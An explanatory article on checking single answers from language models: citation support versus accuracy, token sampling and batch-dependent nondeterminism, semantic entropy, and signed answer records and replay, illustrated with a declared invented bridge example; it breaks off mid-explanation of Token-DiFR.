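# Verifying and attributing individual outputs of generative language models

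## What it means to check one answer

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces more text. Many chatbots, search engines and research tools built on these models attach citations, which are numbered markers or links to pages that are supposed to back up the answer. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, are probably the most widely seen of these products. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month.

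A reader may need to know whether to rely on a particular answer from a language model. This is hard to check because the same question can produce a different answer next time, so the reader cannot count on regenerating the answer to inspect it. The pages the model retrieves or the data it was trained on may also include text it generated earlier, so a source that seems to confirm the answer independently may only be repeating the model's own output.

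The following answer is invented, as are the bridge and both sources. It serves as the running example.

> The Tarn Hollow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]. It is 412 metres long [1][2]. It was the first steel arch bridge in its county [2].

Source 1 is a county archive page from 2009 that gives the date but not the length. Source 2 is a 2026 article that someone made from an earlier answer by the same model, and it contains both the length and the "first" claim. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) checked the citations in 2,848 responses from four generative search engines for AI-generated pages like Source 2. The answer contains three claims, which are statements that can each be true or false independently.

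### How a model writes an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling means picking the token at random according to those probabilities.

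*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Each token has a weight, which is *e* raised to the power of its score divided by a setting called the temperature. Its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. At temperature 1, the top token has a weight of 12.18 out of a total of about 19.13, which gives it a probability of 63.7%. The others get 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, so sampling picks one of them more than a third of the time. The top token's probability rises to 86.9% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at temperature 2.

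Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one draw can change everything after it. Suppose the model had given "412" a probability of 60% and "398" a probability of 25% after the words "It is". The reader sees only the number that was drawn, in a sentence that sounds equally confident either way. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the top-scoring token every time, but the same prompt can still produce a different answer. Servers process many users' requests together, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that the mix of requests in a batch can shift the scores enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

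### Where the content and the citations come from

The figure of 412 metres could have come from either of two sources. One is parametric memory, which is what a model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without retrieved documents. The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for the question and adds them to the model's input.

Search-connected chatbots draw on both retrieved pages and parametric memory, in widely varying proportions. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models and found that GPT-5.3-chat ran a web search for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. They also split answers into claims and looked for the text behind each one. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched pages that the search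 had returned but the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing retrieved and probably came from parametric memory. These claims also scored worst for factuality. On ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

A citation marker does not necessarily show where a sentence came from. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that write text and markers in one pass from systems that finish a draft and then attach citations in a second pass. A marker added in a second pass cannot show this, because the sentence was already written. Markers written along with the text are less reassuring than they look, because the software picks the tokens in "[2]" by the same procedure as the rest of the sentence.

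Some providers prevent citations that point to nothing in the supplied documents. Anthropic's citation feature splits the documents into sentences and has the model cite those, and the developer documentation, *Citations*, guarantees that every citation contains a valid pointer into the documents. A valid pointer can still lead to a sentence that does not support the claim. In the bridge answer, for example, the marker [1] on the length leads to a real archive page.

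### Six questions

"Is this answer right?" usually bundles together six questions. An answer can pass on any one of them and fail on another.

1. **Which system produced it?** A provider's log might settle that a certain model version wrote the bridge answer on a certain day. The log would be just as good if the bridge were 300 metres long.
2. **Would it recur?** Twenty repetitions might all return 412 metres because every run retrieves the same 2026 article. The figure is stable, and the agreement adds no independent source.
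3. **Do its citations support it?** Citation support means that the cited text, read by itself, backs the claim. Source 2 does back "412 metres". The model may nevertheless have produced the figure from parametric memory and added the marker without using the article at all.
4. **Did the cited texts shape it?** Imagine a guidebook that calls some other bridge "the longest in the county until 1960", and an answer that cites the guidebook for "the longest in the county". Take the guidebook away and the model would not have produced the sentence. The guidebook still does not support it.
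5. **Are its sources independent?** Sources are independent when their errors do not come from a common origin. A county archive and an unrelated engineering yearbook could pass that test while an answer cites both of them for a length that appears in neither.
6. **Is it true?** A surveyor might measure the bridge and get 412 metres. The marker [1] on that sentence would remain wrong.

Parts of this list have precedents. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers used "attribution" for two unrelated things: finding a source that backs an output, and finding the training documents that influenced the model to produce it. The same distinction applies to retrieved documents. In medicine, *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific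 claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It observes that citation displays often establish only that the source exists, "and sometimes not reliably".

There is evidence that real answers, like constructed examples, can be supported by their sources without being true, or true without being supported. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google and compared the AI Overviews with their cited pages and with grading rubrics written by physicians. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. Across the sample, the share of an Overview's statements supported by its citations was unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness (a rank correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored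 39.2%.

That weak correlation was to be expected, because the Overviews lost most of their accuracy points for missing content, and checking a citation can't reveal what an answer left out. On shorter questions the correlation was faintly positive, at 0.06. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found no significant link between how often a model cites and how accurate it is, but it compared only six models, so it could have detected little except a very strong link. The evidence is enough to rule out using citations as a proxy for accuracy, though they may still help in tracking down an error.

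### A system's rate and a single answer

Most published figures describe systems rather than individual answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split 7,491 checkable Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages supported 89% of the claims. If each claim has an 89% chance of support, independent of the others, the chance that a ten-claim answer is fully supported is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. To raise that chance to 90%, a system would need support for about 99% of its claims.

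Errors are not independent. The Overviews averaged about 13 claims, and the formula predicts that 22% of answers that long would be fully supported, but Xu and colleagues found 41.9%. Some of the difference comes from short answers, which contain fewer claims that could fail. A three-claim answer like the one about the bridge would be fully supported 70% of the time. Some of it probably comes from errors clustering in the same answers. In 64 Overviews, no claim had support, which independent errors at a rate of 11% would almost never produce except in very short answers. The 11% rate is also uncertain because the crawler skipped social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the failure rate would drop to about 5.3%, and a ten-claim answer would have a 58% chance of being fully supported.

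A rate measured on one set of questions also does not carry over to another. For health topics, Xu and colleagues measured 94.8% support. Agnoli and colleagues, studying the same product less than half a year later, estimated 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Xu's team used trending searches, only 74 of which produced a health Overview, while Agnoli's team used long, conversational questions from a medical benchmark and a different model to judge support. Both numbers may fairly describe what each team measured, but someone reading a single health answer has no good way to choose between them, and neither would help that reader find the sentence about keeping the child awake. A reader can use a rate to decide how suspicious to be beforehand, but finding the bad claim requires examining the answer itself.

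### Who can see what

How thoroughly an answer can be checked depends on who is checking it. A user sees the text and the links, and can open the current versions of the linked pages. That is a small part of what went into the answer. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 addresses per prompt, and its answers cited about four. Users can sometimes recover more. The same researchers worked from 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and these included the search queries and results.

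Software developers who call a model through a provider's programming interface routinely get some of this. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Web search*, each inline citation comes with an address, a title and its position in the text, and a separate field lists every address the model consulted, often more than it cited. Google returns the search queries and a map from segments of the answer to sources. For the bridge answer, a developer might find that the search also returned a page giving 398 metres, which no user would have seen.

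The provider can hold everything else: hidden instructions, the exact model version, the settings, the retrieved passages as they read at the time, and the weights. Outsiders cannot recompute the probabilities behind "412" unless the developer has published the weights. It is useful to keep an answer record, which contains the prompt, settings, model version, retrieved texts and output. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole sequence of inputs, tool calls and results for systems that act in several steps, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

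Even a careful check can go wrong without the retrieved texts. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, which they attributed mainly to weather queries. The forecast pages had changed by the time their crawler reached them, so figures that may well have been correct when Google displayed them looked unsupported.

An auditor's access falls somewhere between a user's and the provider's, depending on what the provider, a contract or a regulator grants. An auditor might get the logs without the weights, or only permission to run queries. Xu and colleagues had no special access. They used an automated browser to type 55,393 queries into Google, and ended by asking for "audit-ready APIs". Agnoli and colleagues were also limited by their access. They offered several explanations for why support and accuracy were unrelated, including that Google's model writes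 the answer first and then looks for matching citations. To decide between these explanations, they would have had to compare the model's answers with and without retrieval, but users can't turn retrieval off on the public search page.

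## What asking the same question again can show

A reader who doubts the length of the Tarn Hollow Bridge can ask the model again. If the second answer is 398 metres instead of 412, the reader may suspect that the model made up the first figure. If it is 412 again, the reader may trust the first figure more. Whether either reaction is reasonable depends on why answers vary. Four things can change between two runs: the random draw of each token, rounding inside the server, the model version, and the pages the search returns.

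Sampling is the easiest source of variation to control. Software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting value called the seed into a fixed sequence of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run with the same seed, model, input and arithmetic will reproduce the same text. The public web pages of the big chatbots don't let users set the temperature, but developers often can, and a temperature of zero removes the random draw. Even then, answers vary because of differences in the arithmetic.

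### Why rounding depends on other people's requests

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. In a format that keeps three digits, for example, adding 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

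Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, gives an example in the programming language Python. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A language model computes a vast number of sums for every token. On a graphics processor (GPU), small programs called kernels divide each sum among the processor's cores in whatever way is fastest for the batch of requests the server is handling at that moment. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in its batch, two cores share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, each core takes whole rows, and the same row is computed as ((a + b) +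 c) + d. Only the order of addition changes, which alters the last digits of the result, and no content leaks from one user's request into another's.

Thinking Machines Lab found that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time, and that the kernels that compute a model's scores normally avoid operations that depend on which core finishes first. These findings don't fit the explanation many engineers had given, that sums vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers, but a user controls only one of those requests, so the answer they get depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which covers a widely used program for running models on servers, also names varying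 batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

### How one token changes the rest of an answer

These rounding differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, but that happens often enough in a long answer to change the text. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

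All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the texts diverged later, among the runs that gave Queens.

Once two answers to the same question differ, they rarely return to the same wording. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42* using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They ran 350 requests one at a time to get a reference text of 512 tokens for each, then repeated them on a server receiving six requests a second. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched the reference before the first difference. For most requests, almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second.

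A rerun can change the wording without changing the claim. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are right. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rerun at temperature zero turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, or the reverse, in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Rounding therefore changes the wording far more often than it changes whether the answer is right. In the bridge example, however, a near-tie between "412" and "398" would be enough to change the claim.

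### What it costs to make a server repeat itself

Thinking Machines Lab proposed batch-invariant computation as a remedy, using kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch. For example, in attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and into a different number of pieces under another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

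With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a test that generated 1,000 short texts with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with improved attention took 42.

SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program, adopted the approach. Gond and colleagues object that it slows down everyone on the server. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When only one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens a second.

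Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text in the ordinary fast way and checks it afterwards. The server recomputes a window of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. It releases the tokens that match. If one doesn't, it discards everything after the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests finished without a correction. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check, so the overhead depends on how many do.

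Zhao and colleagues built a simpler system, CoRun, which processes each prompt by itself and then pads the batch with dummy entries up to its maximum size, so that every step of generating text has the same shape. For a batch of 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds on a standard server, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Across several large models and workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant systems. CoRun guarantees the same text only with the same weights, software and hardware, so an auditor who repeats a run on another type of GPU may get different text.

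Other things besides batch size also vary on a server. The software may cut a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter definition. Inference is deterministic if, for a fixed model and setup, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position in the output.

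The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang did not always meet that standard. Qin and colleagues tested two configurations of each. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, all four failed on every kind of variation, and in vLLM's mode none of the 90 comparisons between different ways of chunking a prompt matched. Even a score mismatch too small to change a token removes the guarantee. Vosti, an engine Qin and colleagues built, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and computer-checked proofs cover its scheduling and its storage of earlier results. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang in its default mode.

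With a deterministic server and a record of the seed, a provider could replay an old answer exactly, which helps to establish where the answer came from but not whether it is true. Such a server may even hide a sign that the answer is unreliable, because at temperature zero it would give 412 metres every time, even if the score for "398" was only slightly lower.

### Model versions and retrieved pages

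Providers replace models and sometimes route requests between them, so a user who reruns a question may unknowingly reach a different model. Hydari and Iqbal list model version and routing among the sources of variation that fixing the seed usually cannot remove. Their practical effect is hard to measure from outside, but one recent study recorded some evidence.

In *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer sent 200 prompts, each asking for a list, to the public web pages of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran every prompt 50 times on each engine for each of two location settings, Germany and the United States. This made 1,200 combinations of prompt, engine and location, and 60,000 responses, all collected within four days in July 2026. The 50 runs of one combination usually took only a few minutes, too short for the web to change much.

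The records for ChatGPT and Gemini usually included a model label. In 101 of the 1,200 combinations, the label varied across the 50 runs. Answers with different labels were slightly less alike than answers with the same label on ChatGPT, but slightly more alike on Gemini. This lack of a consistent effect is only weak evidence that changes of model did not affect how alike the answers were, because a label such as "Flash" does not identify a particular set of weights. Perplexity's records had no label, so they would not show a change of model.

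Two responses to the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time. All 50 runs agreed on the first item in 315 combinations, but they returned the same list in only 65. Some of this variation is harmless, because the prompts included requests for product recommendations and other matters of taste, where several answers can be good. Prompts with objective answers were more stable, so answers to a question about the length of a bridge should differ less than 32% of the time.

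However, a question's subject was a poor predictor of how stable its answers were. Differences between individual prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. A reader therefore has to repeat a question to find out how stable its answer is.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, came closer to finding a cause. They studied Reddit Answers, which answers questions by searching Reddit discussions and lists the posts it used. They derived 10,000 questions from real posts in 20 communities and submitted each question three times, about five hours apart.

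For questions from large communities, two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time. When they did, the two answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of cases. When the posts differed, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. For questions from smaller communities, two runs retrieved the same posts only 24.6% of the time, and when they did, the answers were nearly identical in 74.8% of cases. Goyal and colleagues concluded that essentially all the variation between runs begins with which documents the system retrieves.

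That conclusion is plausible but rests on a correlation, because outsiders cannot give Reddit Answers a fixed set of posts and run it again. The sources and the text would also match together if the service sometimes returned a stored copy of an earlier answer, although the researchers describe it as answering each query afresh. Their measure of "nearly identical" is also too coarse for checking facts. It compares numerical summaries of each answer's overall meaning, so replacing 412 with 398 in a long answer would probably barely change the score.

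On the larger engines, the visible sources explained much less. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top entries. Pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same websites averaged 0.82, compared with 0.77 for pairs that used the same query but cited different websites.

The results from Reddit and ChatGPT may still be compatible. Reddit Answers shows the posts behind an answer, while ChatGPT cites only a small fraction of what its searches return. Two runs can also cite the same website after reading different pages on it. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the variation comes from retrieval, generation or something else, such as experiments the provider runs on its users.

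A developer can test whether retrieval makes the answers vary by saving the retrieved texts and giving the model exactly those texts again, as Hydari and Iqbal advise. If the answers stop varying, retrieval was the cause. An ordinary user can only regenerate the answer, so they can't separate retrieval from the other causes.

### Measuring agreement

If a model has learned a fact well, it should produce that fact every time it is asked, whereas if it is guessing, its answers should differ. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this idea to detect false statements. It samples several responses to the same prompt and checks whether they agree, which requires neither the model's probabilities nor an outside database. The researchers tested it on passages about people written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, after labelling by hand which statements were accurate.

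The best-known successor is semantic entropy, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Entropy measures how widely a set of outcomes is spread. Entropy computed over raw text exaggerates a model's uncertainty, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Semantic entropy counts them as one answer because they mean the same thing.

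The procedure begins by sampling several answers to one question. A second model then compares them and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The simplest version of the measure uses only the share *p* of the answers that falls in each cluster:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over all clusters, and the unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers give 0 nats if they all have the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if they all have different meanings. A fuller version of the method uses the model's token probabilities, if they are available, instead of simple counts.

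Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on trivia, general knowledge, biology, questions people had typed into Google, and arithmetic word problems. They used six open-weight models, all much weaker than current ones. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. They also sampled one answer at a low temperature and marked it right or wrong.

They then tested how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones. Their main score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over raw text and 0.698 for a method in which the model judged whether its own answer was true. This is a real improvement, but the wrong answer still looked more certain than the right one in about one comparison out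 of five.

Longer answers need an extra step, because a second biography of the same person may cover different facts. The researchers split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Likewise, someone who wants to test the length given in the bridge answer should ask "How long is the Tarn Hollow Bridge?" several times, since a rerun of the original prompt might not mention the length.

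### From agreement to truth

Some advice based on this research goes beyond what the research shows. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review from September 2025, describes an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree and calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Agreement supports an answer only under certain assumptions, each of which can be false.

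A handful of samples can miss other answers the model might have given. If a model gives a particular alternative answer one time in ten, ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). When two answers are almost equally frequent, adding runs is a slow way to find out which is more common. In the *Ask Again* data, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues looked at prompts where the two most frequent first items were within ten percentage points of each other. Eight runs identified the more frequent item 51% of the time, and 25 runs did so only 60% of the time.

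Another assumption, still common, is that a model that lacks the right answer will give inconsistent ones. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, describes answers given without enough knowledge as arbitrary or inconsistent from one run to the next. Farquhar and colleagues make a narrower claim. They reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it consistently, and they state that semantic entropy does not address such errors.

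The score of 0.790 understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including the steady ones that the method was never meant to catch. But 0.790 is the relevant figure for a reader who wants to know whether an answer is true, since a steady error is as bad for that reader as an arbitrary one. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, from February 2026, holds that consistency checks often fail when a false answer is fluent and coherent.

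Direct measurements of how often models repeat the same error are scarce, but an experiment by Faghih and colleagues gives some idea. They sampled Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, twice with the same wording on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions. One answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of cases. The wrong answer would come first in half of those, or 3.3% of all pairs. If the model got a third of the questions wrong, a rerun would correct only about one wrong answer in ten. The other nine would be followed by another wrong answer, but some of those would be wrong in a new way, which a reader could notice, so nine in ten is an upper limit on how many errors repeat exactly.

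Given two equivalent phrasings of a question, Qwen3-8B answered one correctly and the other incorrectly in 17.2% of cases. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording the question changed whether the answer was correct more often than resampling did. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for change. The four models in this experiment are small or old by current standards, so the exact rates may not hold for larger or newer ones. It still seems sensible to reword a question when asking it again.

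Answers to a repeated question can also differ when the model is correct. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Their method, which clusters answers by meaning, treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

For search products, the most important assumption is that each run is an independent check of the evidence. In the original experiment, the models answered without documents. Several question sets include passages containing the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues left them out because the models made too few mistakes with them to study. Their results therefore apply to answers from parametric memory. When a model retrieves documents, all its runs may rely on the same page, so they may not be independent.

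### The bridge question, asked ten times

Suppose a developer asks the model for the length of the bridge ten times with search turned on. Nine answers give 412 metres and one gives 398. There are two clusters, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats.

The developer then turns search off and asks ten more times. Now four answers give 412 metres, three give 398 and three give 420:

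−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 ≈ 1.09 nats.

Three equally common answers would give an entropy of 1.10 nats, so the model's parametric memory contains hardly any preference among the three lengths. With search on, the entropy falls by more than two thirds, and a system that withheld high-entropy answers for safety would be much more likely to let the answer through.

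That might be the right decision if the search had found an engineer's survey. But it found Source 2, the article based on an earlier answer by the same model, and all nine runs took the figure from it. If the model copies the article's figure nine times out of ten, whatever the figure is, then nine answers of 412 metres are equally likely whether the bridge is 350 or 412 metres long, because the article contains "412" in either case. The nine answers are therefore not evidence for one length over the other.

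The developer learned what the article contains from the first of the nine answers and learned nothing more about the bridge from the other eight. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than the article itself, which may be very weak. If the earlier answer behind the article also came from parametric memory, the article's author happened to get 412 when the model could almost as easily have produced 398 or 420, and later answers give 412 because the page now exists.

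The single answer of 398 metres is worth checking, even though a majority vote would discard it. The search had also returned a page with that length, and this run may have used it. If whoever wrote the page had measured the bridge, this would be the only one of the ten answers based on a measurement. The developer would learn more from opening the two pages than from another hundred runs.

### What a rerun can prove

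Suppose the user publishes the bridge answer, and a critic asks the same question, gets a different answer and accuses the user of inventing the published one. The failed rerun is very weak evidence for the accusation. In the responses that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected, at most 0.062% of pairs on any engine were identical word for word. Even in the Feynman experiment, with temperature at zero and no retrieval, the most common text appeared in only 7.8% of runs, so a rerun would usually not have reproduced a genuine answer.

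Comparing the claims is fairer than comparing the wording, but it is still inconclusive. If the model gives 412 metres with a probability of 60%, a rerun will contradict or omit that figure 40% of the time, even when the model did produce it in the original output. A rerun that does not reproduce the figure also does not show that the model made it up, because the first run may have retrieved a page that the second one missed.

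Getting the same answer again does not show that it is true. *Ask Again* repeatedly prompted ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to name three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity named the same three other sports in all 100 of its answers. All of these may be genuine folk sports, so perhaps no engine was wrong. But if the engines had been asked for the length of a bridge and had split as consistently between 412 and 398 metres, at least one would have been wrong in every run.

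## Establishing which system produced an answer

Suppose someone posts a screenshot of the bridge answer, which gives a length of 412 metres, and attributes it to a particular chatbot. The provider asks its model the same question and gets 398 metres. The failure to reproduce the answer proves little, and so does the screenshot, which shows only that someone had that text on a screen.

People who say "the model wrote this" may mean that the model could have produced the text, that it did generate the text in some run for some user, or that the provider delivered the text to this user at this time. The first is true of any text to which the model assigns a reasonable probability, including countless answers it never generated. A user who sues over a harmful answer has to show that the provider delivered it to them. A customer who suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper model only needs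 to know which model generated the text.

### What an answer record can settle

The best evidence is a record made when the system produced the answer. It should include the prompt, any hidden instructions, the retrieved texts, the output, the model version, the number format of the weights, the temperature and the seed. It would also need an account or session identifier and a time to tie the answer to a person and a moment. Customers can keep part of this record themselves. For *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Bruckner collected about 326,000 responses from a commercial service and stored each one verbatim with the time, the delay, the company that served it, the reported model name, the token counts and the cost.

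Anyone who holds a record could change it later, but a hash can reveal the change. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing 412 to 398 in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the user keeps the hash from the day of the answer, the provider cannot later produce an altered record that matches it. The provider should add a random value, called a salt, to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who saw only the hash of a short answer could try likely answers until one matched.

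A digital signature links the hash to the provider. The provider computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature on the bridge record shows that someone with the provider's key signed exactly that text, so the provider could hardly deny it. The signature does not show that the named model ran. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Song objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

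The time in a signed record is also only the provider's claim. An outside timestamping service can sign the record's hash together with the time on its own clock, which shows that the record existed by then, though it may be older. To rule out an old answer presented as new, the user's software can send a fresh random number with the question and require that number in the record. Song's system does this and also chains the turns of a conversation by including each turn's hash in the next, so removing or rewriting a turn breaks the chain. The user still has to keep the latest hash, or the provider could present a different chain.

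### What providers and the law supply in 2026

Since August 2026, European law has required providers to mark generated text, but these marks are much weaker evidence than a signed record. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, 2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) and Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) date the duty to 2 August 2026, but BriefTea's news brief *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December.

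Systems already on the market probably had until December to add marks. That would fit Anthropic's commitment in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to have marks in place at launch for models released in the EU from 2 August. Both dates have passed, so the difference matters mainly for answers that older models gave between them, which may carry no mark.

Anthropic puts a statistical watermark in generated text and signed metadata in the C2PA format in generated files, according to UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof*. Text copied out of a chat window therefore has the watermark but no signature. The marking applies worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), and users cannot turn it off. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a post by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, adds that roughly 190 companies have committed to the same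 framework. Uuk notes that Claude's watermark contains no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat, so it cannot establish delivery.

The Act's logging duty comes closer to requiring a record of answers. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. According to Uuk, the high-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the package mostly provided more time. Even once the requirements apply, a general chatbot that answers a question about a bridge will probably not count as high-risk, so whether a record of that answer exists will still depend mainly on the provider's own policy.

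### Replaying a recorded answer

An examiner who has the record and the model's weights can replay the answer by running a trusted copy of the model over the recorded text and checking whether it would have chosen the same tokens. Requiring an exact match would fail many honest providers, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes Token-DiFR, which instead measures how far each recorded token is from the one the trusted copy would choose.

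The method relies on how most serving software samples. For each token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number called Gumbel noise, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's score. It then picks the token with the highest sum. Gumbel noise is −ln(−ln *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. This procedure, known as Gumbel-max sampling, picks each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. The seed determines all the noise, so an examiner with the same seed gets the same noise, and any remaining disagreement about a token must come from the scores.

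The examiner gives the trusted copy the prompt and the whole recorded answer in one pass. The copy computes the scores at every position from the recorded tokens before it, so one disagreement does not affect the rest of the comparison, as it would in a rerun. Processing existing text also takes less computing time than generating it, often with three to five times the throughput.

At each position, let *t\** be the recorded token and *t̂* the token that the examiner's copy picks. With scores ℓ, noise *g* and temperature *T*, the post-Gumbel logit difference is

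δ = (ℓ[*t̂*] + *T*·*g*[*t̂*]) − (ℓ[*t\**] + *T*·*g*[*t\**])

A token's score is called its logit. The difference is zero if the two tokens are the same. Otherwise, it is how far the recorded token's score fell below the other token's.

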